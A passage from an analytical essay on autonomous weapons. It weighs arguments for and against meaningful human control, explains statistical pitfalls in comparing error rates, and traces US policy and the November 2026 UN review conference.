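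He also thinks that a weapon programmed to obey the law of war could still cause too many deaths. He cites an early study by Brandon Schoettle and Michael Sivak of the University of Michigan, who found self-driving cars five times as likely as ordinary cars to be in a crash, though never at fault. In 2017 a self-driving bus stopped correctly behind a taxi but didn't move when the taxi reversed into it. A weapon could likewise follow all its rules and still kill civilians who behaved in ways its designers had not expected.

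Lewis's evidence of human error is strong, but it does not show how often machines err. His cases also make crews look less useful than they are, because investigators mostly examine attacks that went ahead. Suppose planners mistakenly propose 50 attacks on civilians, and crews recognise 35 of the mistakes and refuse to fire. Investigators will later examine only the 15 mistakes that the crews missed, although without the crews all 50 attacks would have gone ahead. Software replacing the crews might catch more than 35 mistakes or fewer, and investigators could not tell which from those 15 cases.

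People also remain useful after the shooting starts. The helicopter pilots at Uruzgan stopped firing when they saw brightly coloured clothes, a sign of women that nobody had told them to look for.

### Control across the targeting process

Ekelhof also wants to look beyond the moment of attack, because staff often select targets long before it. In NATO, the council of member states approves broad sets of targets before the military begins its own process. She therefore wants negotiators to discuss "autonomous targeting" instead of autonomous weapons. She thinks software in the earlier phases could give people more control by helping them understand the situation, but could also lead to an unacceptable loss of control if armed forces introduce it carelessly.

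The Minab attack supports her view. Staff seem to have relied on an outdated database entry, so the main mistake came long before the launch. A treaty limited to weapons that select and attack targets by themselves would also not cover Maven and Lavender, since people approve the attacks based on these systems' output.

But control in the early phases can be weak. Ekelhof says the initial political guidance is often broad and vague, and quotes an American Air Force warning that staff absorbed in daily routine can slip into "blind target servicing". In Afghanistan, crews and ground commanders could also still stop an attack after it had passed the earlier checks. If planners catch 80 of 100 mistaken targets and crews catch half of the remaining 20, removing the crews' check would double the number of mistaken attacks from 10 to 20. NATO's experience is therefore good evidence for adding earlier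 checks, but not for relying on them alone.

How much the planners can check depends on the weapon. They can study a single building before sending a missile to hit it. But if they send a weapon to search 20 kilometres of road for trucks carrying rocket launchers, they have approved only a description, and the software selects the trucks that fit it. It could select a farmer's pickup with a water tank on the back, which none of the planners has seen.

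Human checks also go out of date. Suppose no civilians are near a target at the last human check, and they then arrive at random, one every ten hours on average. The chance that at least one has arrived after *t* hours is 1 − *e*^(−*t*/10), where *e* is about 2.718.

| Time since the last human check | Chance that a civilian has arrived |
|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 0.1% |
| 10 minutes | 2% |
| 1 hour | 10% |
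| 6 hours | 45% |

A drone crew that watches until impact is close to the top row. A weapon that circles for six hours before attacking is in the bottom row, unless its software can detect people who arrive during that time. The software might detect a family walking along the road but would probably miss one that had moved into the house next door.

### The Red Cross and Article 36

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and the British organisation Article 36 both argue from the duties that the law of war gives to people, which include weighing civilian harm against military advantage. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains that the person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. Someone who doesn't know the target can hardly weigh the danger to the people around it.

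In a 2016 paper, Article 36 argued that "meaningful human control" requires the user to have accurate information about the technology and the place where he will use it, and somebody to be able to intervene in time. A person need not fire every shot, since he could activate a weapon for one particular attack. But Article 36 objects to defining "an attack" so broadly that one decision covers many separate situations. A commander who releases a weapon over a whole district for a day has not meaningfully judged each of its attacks.

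The ICRC wants a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or directly target people, and to restrict the rest, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). In 2017 it suggested restricting the types of target, the surroundings, the length of an operation and how far the weapon may move. It has also accepted that people can exercise control during development and activation as well as during the attack. The ICRC and Lewis therefore both value earlier checks, but they disagree about whether a person must still be able to judge the particular attack.

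The drone record gives considerable support to a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, since the mistakes in Kabul, Takhar and Uruzgan all concerned whether people in ordinary clothes were fighters. The case for a ban is weaker on a front line, where soldiers wear uniforms and few civilians remain. Supporters can answer that soldiers surrender or become too badly wounded to fight, and that an army that owns such a weapon may later use it in a town.

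A ban only on autonomous weapons that target people could still leave a large gap. The strike cell in Kabul was following a white Corolla, which an autonomous weapon could have attacked as a "vehicle". In 2021 the ICRC recommended limiting the targets of all other autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, a limit that would exclude the Corolla regardless of who was driving it.

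The record gives less support to the idea that a person's judgement will protect civilians. The Kabul cell was judging a single attack, with live video and eight hours to decide. A defender of meaningful control could reasonably reply that the cell knew too little about the driver, but the same standard would rule out many ordinary drone strikes that commanders now approve. Governments are unlikely to accept it for autonomous weapons without asking why it shouldn't apply to those strikes too.

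Human control could also matter for accountability. After the Uruzgan and Kabul strikes, investigators could ask the people involved why they believed what they did. Software logs can be more complete than anyone's memory, but they may not explain why a neural network labelled an object as a target. Being able to question people did not lead to severe punishment, however. The officers at Uruzgan received reprimands and admonishments, and Lewis notes that only deliberate acts and serious negligence can be war crimes.

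Some objections would remain even if autonomous weapons made fewer mistakes than people. The ICRC considers it ethically unacceptable for sensors and software to determine that a person will die. The UN human rights office warned before the 2026 treaty conference that weapons targeting people could become more accessible to armed groups and criminals, Anews reports. Criminals might target civilians on purpose, and a low error rate would not prevent that.

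### Comparing rates of mistaken attack

Lewis proposes that states measure how often autonomous weapons attack the wrong people and compare this with the rate for other weapons. He cites the philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, who argue that using autonomous weapons poses no moral dilemma if they put civilians at less risk than human soldiers would. Lewis goes further, arguing that states might have a duty to use autonomous weapons if they proved safer, because the law already requires attackers to take feasible precautions in choosing their weapons.

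This test is useful because its results could count against either side. But it needs data that armed forces rarely collect and almost never publish. For every engagement, including those that harmed nobody, they would have to record the kind of mission, how many civilians were nearby, and whether a person or the software identified the target. Someone would also have to establish who died without relying on the sensors that guided the attack, because using the same sensors could repeat the original mistake.

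Unequal investigation could determine whether human-approved or autonomous weapons appear safer. Suppose each kind makes 20 mistakes in 1,000 engagements. Investigators find 15 of the mistakes made with human-approved weapons, because crews watched the attacks and kept the video, but only 5 of those made by autonomous weapons, because jamming had cut the links and no video survived. The autonomous weapons would appear three times as safe without being any safer. This problem is likely to arise because armed forces want autonomous weapons partly for places where communications fail.

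A comparison would also need about 2,300 engagements with each kind of weapon to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference between a 2 per cent error rate and a 1 per cent rate at the usual level of statistical significance. Raman and colleagues' data for Pakistan cover only 430 strikes. If developers changed the software every few months, they could not safely combine results from different versions.

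Armed forces could gather some of the evidence by running the software alongside ordinary drone crews, without letting it attack anyone, and recording when it would have fired. Once investigators had established who the people on the ground were, the armed forces could compare the software's choices with the crews'. This would be a fairer test than a manufacturer's demonstration, but it would miss some dangers, because enemies would have no reason to practise deceiving software that controlled no weapon.

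A fair test of autonomous weapons should also include drone crews with software that looks for civilians. If autonomous weapons made 10 mistakes per 1,000 engagements and unaided crews made 20, Lewis's argument would support using the autonomous weapons. But if crews with the software made 5, the duty to take feasible precautions would be a reason to keep the crews.

### Rates from the open sea and air defence

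Lewis recommends using autonomous weapons first in settings where civilians are rare or easy to identify, such as underwater warfare and air defence. This would limit the harm while armed forces learned how the weapons behave, but a good record at sea would not show that the same weapon was ready for use in a town.

Part of the reason is that targets are rare in a town, so a larger share of the software's alerts are false. The task is also different. An air-defence system can use speed and path to distinguish a missile from most other objects, although the Patriot system mistook a jet for a missile. In a town, the deciding fact may be that a man left the Taliban years ago, and training software on missiles would not help it detect that.

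Combining results from different settings can even reverse a comparison. The following numbers are invented.

| | Open sea: mistakes / engagements | Towns: mistakes / engagements | Combined error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | 9 / 900 | 20 / 100 | 2.9% |
| Human-approved weapons | 1 / 100 | 90 / 900 | 9.1% |

Both kinds of weapon have a 1 per cent error rate at sea. In towns, the rate is 20 per cent for autonomous weapons and 10 per cent for the other kind. But when the two settings are combined, the autonomous weapons' error rate is less than a third of the other kind's, because commanders used them mostly at sea. A minister who saw only the combined rates could approve autonomous weapons for use in towns, where they did worse.

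The same thing could happen within a single town if commanders gave the clearest targets to the software and the doubtful ones to people. Comparing error rates is therefore useful mainly for deciding whether a particular weapon is safe enough for a particular use, and can't show whether autonomous weapons in general are safer than people.

### American policy in 2026

The main American rule is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems. The 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", as quoted in AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). It does not require a person to approve each attack. The armed forces may develop autonomous weapons, though many types need senior officials' approval and all need realistic testing.

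The word "appropriate" allows people to exercise judgement earlier in the process, as Lewis suggests, or to exercise very little, because the directive sets no minimum amount of time or information for the person responsible.

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement* suggests that the update could radically change the American approach. No public report of a new version seems to have appeared by December, so it is unclear whether the 2023 text still applies.

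The Pentagon had already revised its doctrine for choosing targets in April, without announcing it. Bloomberg reviewed the document, and NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carries Bloomberg's account. The doctrine says that a human in the loop initiates actions in current systems, and anticipates a move to systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". That would put the person on the loop, like the Patriot operator. The doctrine adds that the speed of future warfare may require fully autonomous systems. It notes "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and the need for clear ethical guidelines, but does not supply any.

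A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This is compatible with the doctrine, since the official was describing present practice and the doctrine concerns the future. But the statement does not commit the Pentagon to keeping a human in the loop.

A company can try to impose its own limits by contract. Anthropic asked for assurances that the military would not use its technology in fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth insisted that the Pentagon be free to use it in any way the Pentagon considered lawful. According to AP, the company sued after Trump tried to stop federal agencies from using Claude and Hegseth sought to label Anthropic a supply chain risk. Under Trump's June memorandum, agencies must, as far as the law allows, end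 contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Company restrictions are therefore a weak substitute for a public rule, because the government can look for a supplier that doesn't ask for any.

### The November 2026 review conference

The law of armed conflict already applies to autonomous weapons, but no treaty specifically covers them. UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for states to conclude one by the end of 2026. In August, the ICRC (2026) published a working paper on what a binding instrument should include. Before the convention's review conference in November, a group of government experts then agreed on elements an instrument might contain, but not on whether it should be legally binding.

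Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. Halfway through the conference, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in support of such an instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention's 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them could have blocked the proposal.

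The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise. Over the next two years, the experts will develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted the lack of an immediate mandate to negotiate one. Without that mandate, states could spend the two years writing detailed rules and then adopt them as voluntary guidance, or adopt nothing.

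The ICRC repeated its case at the UN Security Council on 24 November. In *ICRC president*, Spoljaric (2026) argued that fighting must stay within the limits of human control, whatever weapons or technology armed forces use.

States that want to move faster could negotiate outside the convention, as states did for the treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. Anews reports that 163 states backed a UN General Assembly resolution in October calling for negotiations on an instrument, though some of them may want a weaker text than the 98 on the campaign's list do. Such a treaty would not need American, Russian or Israeli consent, but it would bind those countries only if they joined.
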